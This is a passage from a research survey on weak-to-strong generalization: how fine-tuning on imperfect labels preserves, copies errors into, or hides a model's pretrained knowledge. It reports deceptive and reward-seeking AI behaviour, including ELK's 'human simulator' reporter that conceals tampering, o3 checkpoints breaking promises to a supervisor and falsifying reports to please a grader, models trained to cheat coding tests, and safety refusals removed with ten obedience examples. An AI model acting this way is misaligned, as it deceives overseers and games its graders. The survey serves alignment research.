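Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study those other inputs mathematically. They prove that a small network can learn one task from a weak supervisor while keeping its features for other tasks. In their model, a list x of d numbers represents a prompt and a response, and the true reward is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

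Each task has its own direction, θ. The product θ·x measures how far the input x extends in that direction, and the function r turns this into a score. One term might score code for correctness and another might score politeness.

For each task, pretraining has identified a *subspace*, a smaller set of s dimensions that contains the right direction. The strong model still has to learn the exact direction from the weak labels. In the researchers' simulation, d is 1,024 and s is 128.

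The strong model has a separate group of neurons for each task. Each neuron has a weight vector of length 1, and its alignment with a task is the dot product of that vector with the task's direction. A neuron with an alignment of 1 points exactly in the task's direction. The supervisor has learned only the target task. At each step, the strong model produces an input that lies almost entirely in the target's subspace, and the supervisor scores it. The training rule limits this score to a narrow range, multiplies the result, z, by e^z, and uses the product to update every neuron.

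Awano and Suzuki prove that after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed share of the target's neurons have an alignment of at least 1 − ε with the target direction, where ε is the permitted error. The number of steps depends on the size of the subspace and not on d, so what the model learned in pretraining makes the search much shorter.

For a neuron belonging to another task, they prove that the loss of alignment is at most of the order of

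(overlap with the target's subspace)² + ε + χ/√s.

The overlap is the length of the part of the neuron's weight vector that lies in the target's subspace. The number χ is small when the other task has many more neurons than the target, or when its weight in the reward is much smaller than the target's.

These guarantees depend on four main conditions:

- **The supervisor must be nearly correct.** Its errors in direction and in average score must be at most about 1/√s, which is 0.09 in the simulation. The permitted error ε also cannot be smaller than the supervisor's error, apart from logarithmic factors.
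- **The inputs must lie almost entirely in the target's subspace.** An input with no component in some direction cannot change the weights in that direction, as in the linear network of Kumar and colleagues.
- **The target's reward function must be even.** It has to give the same score to θ·x and −θ·x. Otherwise, the training signal contains a constant push towards the target direction, which acts on every neuron and overwrites the other tasks.
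- **The other tasks must have small values of χ.** If they don't, the training signal for the target moves their neurons too much.

The first condition means that the theorem does not show a student beating its supervisor on the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it learns the target and keeps other abilities that the supervisor never had. This differs from a positive PGR. The condition on even functions also excludes rewards that rise steadily with honesty or correctness, which are the simplest kind a developer might want.

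The simulation compared weak supervision with ordinary fine-tuning on two tasks with somewhat similar directions. Weak supervision brought the target's neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 and left the other task's neurons at about 1.0. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the other task's neurons turned towards the target and reached an alignment of about 0.8 with it, so they lost their own feature. Readers could easily misread this comparison as evidence that weak labels are safer than correct ones.

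But ordinary fine-tuning here used the true reward for the target task, with some random noise. The model forgot the other task because fine-tuning drew inputs from all directions equally and used a different training rule. A perfect supervisor would also meet every condition the theorem places on the weak model. With the same inputs and training rule, correct labels would therefore preserve the other features at least as well as weak labels, whose errors only make the guarantee looser.

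The proof also does not cover training the output layer, where much of the damage occurs on the distortion view. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting this layer to the supervisor's scores would push the output weights for all other tasks towards zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. The model would still have the features but stop using them. They suggest penalizing movement of the output layer away from its starting point, a form of anchoring.

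They also suggest that generative fine-tuning succeeds because training on text about the target task may concentrate the model's inputs in the target's subspace, as their theorem requires. The same training could pull the neurons of other tasks into that subspace and make them easier to overwrite.

### Pretraining as a warm start

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about how good the starting features must be. In its mathematical model, the right answer depends on one direction v*, and the supervisor uses a different direction only partly aligned with v*. The student starts with its own direction w and adjusts it to fit the supervisor's labels.

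If w starts at random, its dot product with v* is typically about 1 over the square root of d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. For tasks with no simple linear or quadratic trend, the student then learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if the labels are correct. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by a method that finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. If this direction is close to v*, the student has a warm start.

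Let r be the student's distance from v*. Near v*, the correct part of the training signal pulls the student inwards with a strength of at least μr², and the supervisor's bias pushes it outwards with a strength of at most φr. Here μ describes how steeply the error rises away from the truth, and φ is a limit on the bias. The inward pull is stronger whenever r is greater than φ/μ. With enough steps, the upper bound on the student's average squared distance from the truth approaches

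7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²,

where δ sets the size of the training steps and G measures the randomness of the updates. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but more labels from the same supervisor do not reduce the second. A supervisor with half the bias would make the second term four times smaller.

The theorem applies only if pretraining has already brought the student very close to the truth. For the three functions Yao and colleagues worked through, the region in which it holds extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth. At 6.1 degrees, the student's dot product with v* is already 0.994. The theorem's limit on the supervisor's bias then means φ can be at most about 5 percent of μ. The researchers stress that these are worst-case figures, and in their simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

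Even in the simulations, much of the student's advantage existed before training. The supervisor had a dot product of 0.5 with v*, which puts it at a distance of 1 from the truth. The students that did well started closer, with dot products of 0.7 and 0.9, or distances of 0.77 and 0.45. Weak labels brought them closer still at first, but with long training they moved back towards the supervisor's error.

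Yao and colleagues tested real language models, using 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, another openly released base model. Models with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, with 4,000 examples for each. Students built from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the models that labelled their data. Accuracy rose with later checkpoints, then levelled off and fluctuated.

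This is good evidence that pretraining supplies something weak labels cannot, but weaker evidence about whether weak labels preserve it. Yao and colleagues report accuracy for a linear output layer on a frozen model, so the labels could not have damaged or improved the features.

They also trained probes on correct labels and found that a checkpoint's probe accuracy predicted how well its weakly supervised student would do. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy explained between 44 and 90 percent of the variation, depending on the model and the dataset. This close relationship is not surprising, however, because both the probe and the student are linear classifiers on the same kind of frozen features.

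A student can sometimes beat its supervisor without pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives conditions under which this happens with random features, which contain no learned knowledge. In two of the regimes it covers, the student wins exactly when the more complex parts of the target function are negligible compared with the teacher's error. A larger student can sometimes smooth out a teacher's mistakes simply because those mistakes are harder to fit than the main pattern. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to language models. A positive PGR is therefore not enough to show that weak labels brought out existing knowledge. The checkpoint test is stronger evidence, because students with the same architecture and supervisor failed when they had little pretraining.

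### Abilities outside the target task

A model can improve on the task its supervisor teaches and get worse at others. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this by using a small model that specialises in mathematics to train a larger one. The larger model generates its own solutions and learns to match the small model's token probabilities on them. Although training used only mathematics, the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the small model's 51.8.

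On IFBench, which measures instruction following, the student's score fell from 26.3 to 25.9. The researchers suggest that the student absorbed some of the small model's limitations, and a modified version of their method raised the score to 27.0. The 0.4-point drop is too small to establish that explanation. Still, the two results show that a large gain on one kind of problem does not guarantee any gain on another. Neither benchmark measures what the student represents about honesty or harm.

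## The view that the model learns the labeller's mistakes

According to the imitation view, a model learns its labeller's mistakes because training rewards it for reproducing them. The loss on imperfect labels is lowest when the model predicts exactly what the labeller would answer, right or wrong. A capable model may therefore learn to predict the labeller instead of judging the task. It need not lose any knowledge, since its features may still contain the right answer even though its output depends on what it knows about how the labeller tends to answer.

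### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the worry with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system is built around a predictor, which takes camera footage and planned actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. But to predict the footage correctly after such a plan, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering.

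To get at that knowledge, the developers add a second output to the predictor, a *reporter* that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to judge with confidence. Two very different reporters would answer correctly on these scenes. A *direct translator* bases its answers on what the predictor has computed about the diamond's position. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. When tampering would fool a person, the direct translator reports it, but the human simulator answers that nothing is wrong.

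If every training label is correct, the two reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear which one training would find. Labelling mistakes give the human simulator the lower loss. If people label 1,000 scenes and a trick fools them in 20, the direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and the human simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem is hard enough without them, but mistakes are common in training on weak labels.

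Like the reporter, a reward model adds a new output to features that the model learned for another purpose. A score that tracks what annotators would approve fits their choices better than one that tracks quality. The features for quality can survive this training. In the vault example, the predictor still needs its knowledge of tampering to predict the footage.

The human simulator is difficult to rule out by penalizing it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A direct translator's answers vary more than a simple human simulator's because they also depend on events off camera. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

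These arguments show that imitation is possible, not that it happens. That depends on how easily a real model can predict its labeller.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must be copying some mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 78 percent, the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on at least 8 percent of them. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

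Students also copied more of their supervisors' errors as training went on. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Because the student had seen each comparison at most once, it must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new comparisons, rather than memorizing individual labels. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout.

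Burns and colleagues estimated the harm from this late copying by using correct labels to choose when to stop training, which developers with only weak labels could not do. Stopping at that point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward models. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. These figures may be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value.

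Early stopping helps here, although it failed against feature distortion, because these students learned much of the task before they learned the errors.

Five points is a small part of the shortfall on reward models, where PGR was usually around 10 percent. When Burns and colleagues combined generative fine-tuning with stopping at the ideal point, PGR reached only 30 to 40 percent. Late copying therefore can't be the main reason that weak labels work so poorly for reward models. The student may copy errors from the first steps of training, which no stopping rule can prevent, or it may lack a clear concept of what the annotators want.

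The evidence from chess is more worrying. The base models' pretraining data included many chess games, and the models could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students were less accurate than their base models had been. PGR can hide this loss because it compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with its own starting point.

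Label errors may not be the only cause. Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, and on hard puzzles these models did about as well as the base model or slightly worse. But the weak supervisors had labelled puzzles of every difficulty, so a lack of hard puzzles can't easily explain why their students fell behind the base model.

Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by training in smaller steps. The weak model labelled data for a somewhat larger model, which labelled data for a still larger one, which labelled data for the final student. This raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

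### When errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although both had the same training objective. If copying depended only on a student's capacity to fit the labels, the larger students should have copied more of the mistakes.

This supports the elicitation view, but it may not carry over to human labellers. Pretraining probably teaches a base model little about the mistakes small language models make. It includes an enormous amount of human writing, including human mistakes, so the model can probably predict people much better. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may overstate how well models learn from people.

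One experiment tested an extreme version of the concern that the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. Every prompt included a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could copy the answer just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The student had the same pretraining and had lost no knowledge of the subject, but knowing the right answer did little to stop it from giving the supervisor's answer once that was easy to find.

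The earlier comparison of random flips with flips on the longest prompts showed that the same number of errors can have very different effects. A smaller experiment by Burns and colleagues separates the two kinds of error more cleanly. They froze the features of a mid-sized model on a set of science questions. The supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor used only some of the features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to reach the same accuracy as the supervisor, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

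They then combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered to about the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, but no further, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Since the features were frozen, none of this shortfall came from damage to them.

### Reinforcing the student's own answers

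If the student copies mistakes because the loss rewards it, a different loss might help. Burns and colleagues added a term that reinforces the student's own confident answers, including those that contradict the label. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the student's probability of yes and w(x) the supervisor's. The *confidence loss* is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x)),

where CE is cross-entropy, and h(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this is the same as training on the single soft label

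(1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x).

Suppose the right answer is yes, and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.40 while the student gives it 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5 and an α of 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Ordinary training would pull the student down from 0.70 towards 0.40, while the confidence loss pushes it up towards 0.85.

The same mechanism can also strengthen a mistake. If the supervisor gives the right answer 0.80 and the student gives it 0.45, the target is 0.20, and the student moves further from the truth. The method therefore depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. Burns and colleagues start α at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn the task from the labels. They also set the threshold so that half of each batch counts as a yes, which is reasonable for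 their balanced datasets but would need changing for unbalanced ones.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. When the gap between the models was large, the benefit from ideal early stopping also shrank from 15 points to about 5.

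The confidence loss adds no outside information about the right answers, so most of what the student needed to approach the ceiling must have come from its pretraining and the same weak labels. But the confidence loss acts throughout training, so the result doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning had done to what the model knew from pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning might have erased some of that knowledge, and the confidence loss might have protected it.

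The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and hurt performance on some datasets. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, average PGR was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. By then the student's own confident answer was probably a copy of the supervisor's, and the loss reinforced it. Future models could fail in the same way if they predict human labellers easily.

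### How a student can unlearn what it has learned

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) offers an explanation for the rise and fall in accuracy. In its mathematical model, each input consists of two signals and a patch of random noise. An easy signal always points in the same direction for a given label, while a hard signal can appear as v or −v. The supervisor is linear, so any weight that helps it with v hurts it equally with −v, and its accuracy is no better than chance when an input contains only hard signals. The student has a second layer and can use some neurons for v and others for −v.

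Some inputs contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from them. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, at some point early in training the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong. Its error on new inputs is then close to zero.

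Further training can undo this. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85 percent accurate, the student became almost perfect and then got worse. In such runs, accuracy often levelled off near or even below the supervisor's.

They suggest that this happens because each example's influence changes during training. As in Tomihari and Sato's formula, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the student gives to its label, so wrong labels gain influence as the student gives the true answer a higher probability. In the simulation, hard signals with correct labels were about twice as common as hard signals with wrong labels. If the student gives the true answer the same probability in all of these examples, the two groups balance when that probability is two thirds, since 2 × 1/3 equals 1 × 2/3. Above two thirds, the wrong labels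 have more total influence, and training weakens the student's response to the hard signal.

Oh and colleagues observed this forgetting and explained it informally, but they left the proof open. They also tested the theory on altered images of handwritten digits. The student did 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 training examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The pattern fits the theory, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of one to four points across runs.

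Unlike a pretrained model, the student model in this theory starts from random weights, so anything it forgets was learned earlier from the same weak labels, not from pretraining. Its output layer is also fixed, so it can stop relying on the hard signal only by changing its features. A reward model could instead keep the signal in its features and give it less weight in the output layer. The theory therefore explains why wrong labels gain influence late in training, but it doesn't show whether a real model would erase the knowledge or just stop using it.

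### Errors that more data does not remove

The tension between fitting the supervisor and improving on it also appears in a more general result. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure all errors and disagreements by KL divergence. If D is the disagreement between supervisor and student, they prove that

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C√D,

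where C is a positive constant. Training on weak labels makes D smaller, so the better the student fits its labels, the less it can improve on them. A large D is no guarantee of success, though, because the student could also disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is right.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) argues that pulling the fine-tuned model towards the original does not solve the problem. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and alignment as choosing one of them. The weak labels come from the right concept but contain errors. In one example, the small model Falcon 7B answers questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it uses the right style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

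They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such answers and asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". The original model had listed several. The fine-tuned model greeted the user like a pirate and told the user to come up with the rhymes instead of giving any. It had learned both the pirate persona and the supervisor's poor answers.

In the mathematical version, the student fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η holds it near the original model. Its expected error is at least

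(1/(1 + η))² · E_w + (η/(1 + η))² · E_o

plus a term that is never negative. E_w is the squared bias of the supervisor and E_o that of the original model, which has not yet settled on the right concept. If both are 1, this expression is 1 with no penalty, falls to 0.5 at η = 1, and climbs back towards 1 as the penalty grows. A moderate pull can help, but no strength removes the error, because the student can only trade one bias for the other.

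One proposed remedy is to improve the labels before training. The strong model is given several weakly labelled examples in its prompt and answers each question afresh. A developer can then fine-tune on these refined answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 copied the pirate style of Falcon's answers but correctly named Paul Newman. This method's success is further evidence that the knowledge was available before fine-tuning on the flawed answers.

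Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, that refinement also leaves a permanent error. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from flawed examples, and it will sometimes infer the wrong one. If this happens 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of the refined labels come from the wrong concept, however many labels the developer collects. On grade-school mathematics problems, refined labels gave worse results than answers from a capable model, and ordinary training on weak answers taught GPT-3.5-Turbo no mathematical reasoning. They describe a statistical procedure that would avoid the permanent error in theory, but they consider it an idealization that may not be practical.

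These negative results seem to contradict the analysis by Lang and colleagues, in which a student corrects its supervisor, because the two make different assumptions about the student. In the regression model behind the bound above, the student can represent the supervisor's biased rule exactly, so nothing stops it from learning that rule. Lang and colleagues assume that the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without getting similar inputs wrong. The experiment with frozen features on science questions supports both analyses, because students copied errors that they could represent and averaged out errors that followed no pattern.

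Even a student that cannot represent the supervisor's error may perform worse because of it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies labels that depend partly on an irrelevant cue. In its running example, photographs usually show waterbirds over water and land birds over land. A supervisor trained on these photographs may use the background as well as the bird to assign labels.

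In their theory, both models train only a linear layer on fixed features. The student's success depends on whether the minority's share of the data it trains on matches the share in the data that trained the supervisor. Take the case where the student's features for the background have nothing in common with the supervisor's, and let M measure how strongly the background separates the two groups. Suppose the supervisor learned from data with a 40 percent minority, the student trains on photographs with a 10 percent minority, and the test set is evenly split. With unlimited weak labels, and leaving out a common factor, the errors are

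supervisor: 2 + M(0.5 − 0.4)²

student: 1 + M(0.1 − 0.4)².

The 2 and the 1 represent ordinary estimation error for the simplest supervisor the theory allows. At M = 20, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8, so the student is worse than its supervisor however many weak labels it gets. If the student's photographs also had a 40 percent minority, its error would be 1, even with the same supervisor. This is a practical risk for developers, who often collect the data for weak labelling separately from the data that trained the labeller.

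Liu and colleagues propose training the student on all the weak labels, then again on the examples where it is most confident. This consistently improved results across ten supervisor-student pairs and required no information about which photographs belonged to the minority. Like the confidence loss, the method relies on the student's own predictions. Burns and colleagues had instead tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and found that this helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60 percent accuracy.

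### Learning what the grader rewards

Recent evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that training can also move a large model towards its grader's preferences. In this kind of training, a grader scores the model's answers instead of supplying labels to copy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model could do well by learning what the grader rewards, much as a human simulator does well by learning what people would say.

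*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers compared two copies because a model that learns only of the grader's preference might assume that its developers share it.

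Both copies were then given a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

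The pattern also held for trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less when two of these other parties conflicted with each other, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

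Højmark and colleagues checked their method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Another version, which outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, responded far more strongly to the grader's preferences than the unmodified model did. Its coding style shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

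The study shows that o3's behaviour depends on the grader, and that o3 keeps the ability to behave differently. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 percent of cases, but kept it in 91 percent once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The study doesn't show that o3 copied a weaker model's errors, because no weaker model labelled its training data.

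## The view that knowledge is hidden rather than erased

A fine-tuned model that stops giving correct answers may have lost access to its knowledge without losing the knowledge itself. People who hold this view point out that accuracy can fall suddenly and that very little training can restore it. For example, Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model that at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. They trained it on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and it stopped refusing. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought its safety score back to about 99 percent.

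Ten examples seem far too few to erase the results of extensive safety training, but refusal is a simple habit, and ten examples of it might also teach it to a model that never had it. Facts about invented people are better evidence that fine-tuning hides knowledge rather than erasing it.

### Facts that survive a fall in accuracy

In the biography experiment described earlier, the model learned to answer questions about 100,000 invented people and then trained on 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the original group collapsed, but brief retraining restored it. Recovery was measured more strictly than the collapse, because a recovered answer had to match exactly, while the earlier score counted only the first token.

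Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost *task alignment*, their term for the ability to apply knowledge to a task (unrelated to a model's values). They base this partly on how training changed the weights. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the earlier question training had, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the lowest layers in very different directions.

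They therefore froze the input embeddings and the lowest layers during training on the new people. With seven layers frozen and training stopped early, accuracy on the old people ended at 44 percent instead of 11, and the model still learned the new people almost perfectly. Mixing in 20 percent of the old questions brought accuracy on the old people to 77 percent, but required the old data.

Freezing also preserved refusals. The ten obedience examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with harmful requests to 99.8 percent without freezing, but to only 1.2 percent with its six lowest layers frozen. Freezing worked less well when the model had to learn new facts. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct a series of factual edits, freezing three layers throughout lowered the success rate from 62 to 54 percent.

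### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues do without retraining on old questions. In their experiment, old facts return although the model never sees them again.

The researchers trained a small transformer on facts about two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until it recalled every fact. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the people in A and the other for those in B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people and no old ones.

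When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they came only from B's half, recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12 percent. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and later slowly declined. These three phases were clearer in a version of the network with feed-forward layers, which ordinary language models also have. There, recall of A fell to about half, returned to 93 percent, and then declined to 75 percent.

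At its lowest point, the first network recalled only 12 percent of A's facts, but for 86 percent of A's facts it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half. It was giving answers from the wrong half rather than confusing A's people with one another.

### A shift shared by all facts

Palit and colleagues explain this with a much simpler network, an associative memory. It stores each fact as a *key*, which stands for the question, and a *value*, which is the answer. The key for fact i is

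k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e,

where μ is a direction that all keys share and e is a random direction specific to the fact. The number α sets how much the keys have in common. One matrix turns the key into a hidden state h, a normalization step rescales h to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for every possible answer.

A training step on a new fact also moves the hidden state of an old one, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The same rule held in the linear network of Kumar and colleagues, where an input at right angles to the training data kept its old features. Here no fact is at right angles to the others. The random parts of two keys barely overlap, so every pair overlaps by about α, and each old hidden state moves at the rate

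dh/dt = −α · δ,

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Since δ is the same for every old fact, all their hidden states move together.

The average δ is large only if the errors on the new facts point in the same direction. At first, the model spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers, but all the correct answers are in B's half, so training on each new fact shifts probability towards that half. If the new answers come from both halves, these shifts mostly cancel.

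Suppose the model scores the correct answer to an old question in A at 6, the best wrong answer in A's half at 3, and the best answer in B's half at 2. A shift that adds 5 to every score in B's half raises its best answer to 7, so the model now answers wrongly. But the correct answer still scores higher than the best wrong answer in A's half, 6 to 3, and removing the shift would make the model right again.

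Training removes much of the shift by itself because of the normalization. Let s be the length of the shared part of a hidden state and σ the length of the part specific to one fact. After rescaling to length 1, the specific part has length σ/√(s² + σ²). With σ = 1, it shrinks from 1 to 0.32 as s grows from 0 to 3. Early in training this helps, because the specific parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new people, a large s drowns out what it has learned, so training reduces s. In the researchers' simplified equation, s grows when

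σ · γ(shared) − s · γ(specific)

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The two γ terms measure how much each part of the hidden state favours the correct new answers over the model's current guesses. γ(shared) drops to about zero once the guesses have moved to the right half. γ(specific) starts negative and turns positive as the model learns the new facts, and at that point the shift begins to shrink. Without normalization, the second term disappears and the collapse is permanent.

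The shift happens long before the learning that reverses it. With n new facts, a fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the component shared by all the errors affects every hidden state with weight α. In the simulation, n is 128 and α is 0.5, so the shared component has 64 times the weight.

The slow decline has a different cause. The random parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact also moves each old one by a small, different amount. These movements accumulate because nothing in the training reverses them. When the model gets an old fact wrong, it is twice as likely to give the answer to the new fact with the most similar key as the answer to a random new one. This loss is real, and preventing the shift does not stop it. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared part of every update, the collapse never happened, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled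 45 percent of A, compared with 51 percent after ordinary training.

### Removing the shift from trained models

In the transformer with feed-forward layers, the researchers subtracted the average change in answer scores across all of A's facts about the same attribute. When recall of A was at its lowest, this raised it from 53 to 99 percent.

They then tracked 422 facts that a real base model, OLMo 2 1B, had learned in pretraining, of which it recalled 87 percent. In one run they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly chosen employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. In another they used real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. Recall of the old facts dropped in both runs, but it recovered only in the run with invented people. A product's name often suggests the kind of company that makes it, so the shared direction kept helping the model with the new answers,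 and training never reversed the shift.

A real language model has no single set of hidden states to average over, so the researchers edited the weights instead. For each weight matrix in the transformer blocks, they took the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest component, a single direction that accounted for about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical change. The table gives recall of the old facts in percent. For the small transformers, "early" is the lowest point of the collapse and "late" is step 1,200. For OLMo 2, "early" is step 80 and "late" is step 400.

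| Model | Early, as trained | Early, edited | Late, as trained | Late, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, attention layers only | 12 | 57 | 29 | 37 |
| Small transformer with feed-forward layers | 54 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| OLMo 2 1B, invented people | 28 | 77 | 38 | 70 |
| OLMo 2 1B, real products | 73 | 88 | 55 | 79 |

Removing a random component of the same size did not change recall. In the run with real products, OLMo 2 had lost 32 points by step 400, and the edit restored 24 of them, so most of the loss was in access to knowledge the model still had.

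The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, cutting its recall of the new manufacturers from 100 to 66 percent. For a fairer comparison, Palit and colleagues tested the unedited model at the point in training when it had also reached 66 percent. It recalled 72 percent of the old facts, 7 points less than the edited model. The edit therefore does more than undo some of the training, but stopping training earlier would give much of the same benefit.

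### Good features and biased outputs

Knowledge can also be hidden without any change in a model's features, if the output layer gives the right feature too little weight. The hypothetical reward model that gives long answers higher scores is one example, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found the same pattern in real classifiers in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

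Researchers trained an image model, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell waterbirds from land birds using pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every land bird over land. On test pictures with mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38 percent. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, that figure rose to 94 percent, about the same as for a model trained on a balanced set of pictures. The model could recognise the birds but had been relying on the background.

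In most of their experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features frozen and replaced the output layer with a new one trained on a small balanced dataset. This raised worst-group accuracy on the standard version of the bird task from 75 to 93 percent. The method also worked on text. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another had come to rely on words such as "no" and "never", and a new output layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 66 to 75 percent. A classifier of toxic comments improved from 56 to 70 percent on the same measure.

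The features do not always survive. In one test, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise. The researchers could not accurately decode the vehicle from the features when the digit predicted the label perfectly, but they could when the digit mispredicted the label in as few as 1 percent of the training images.

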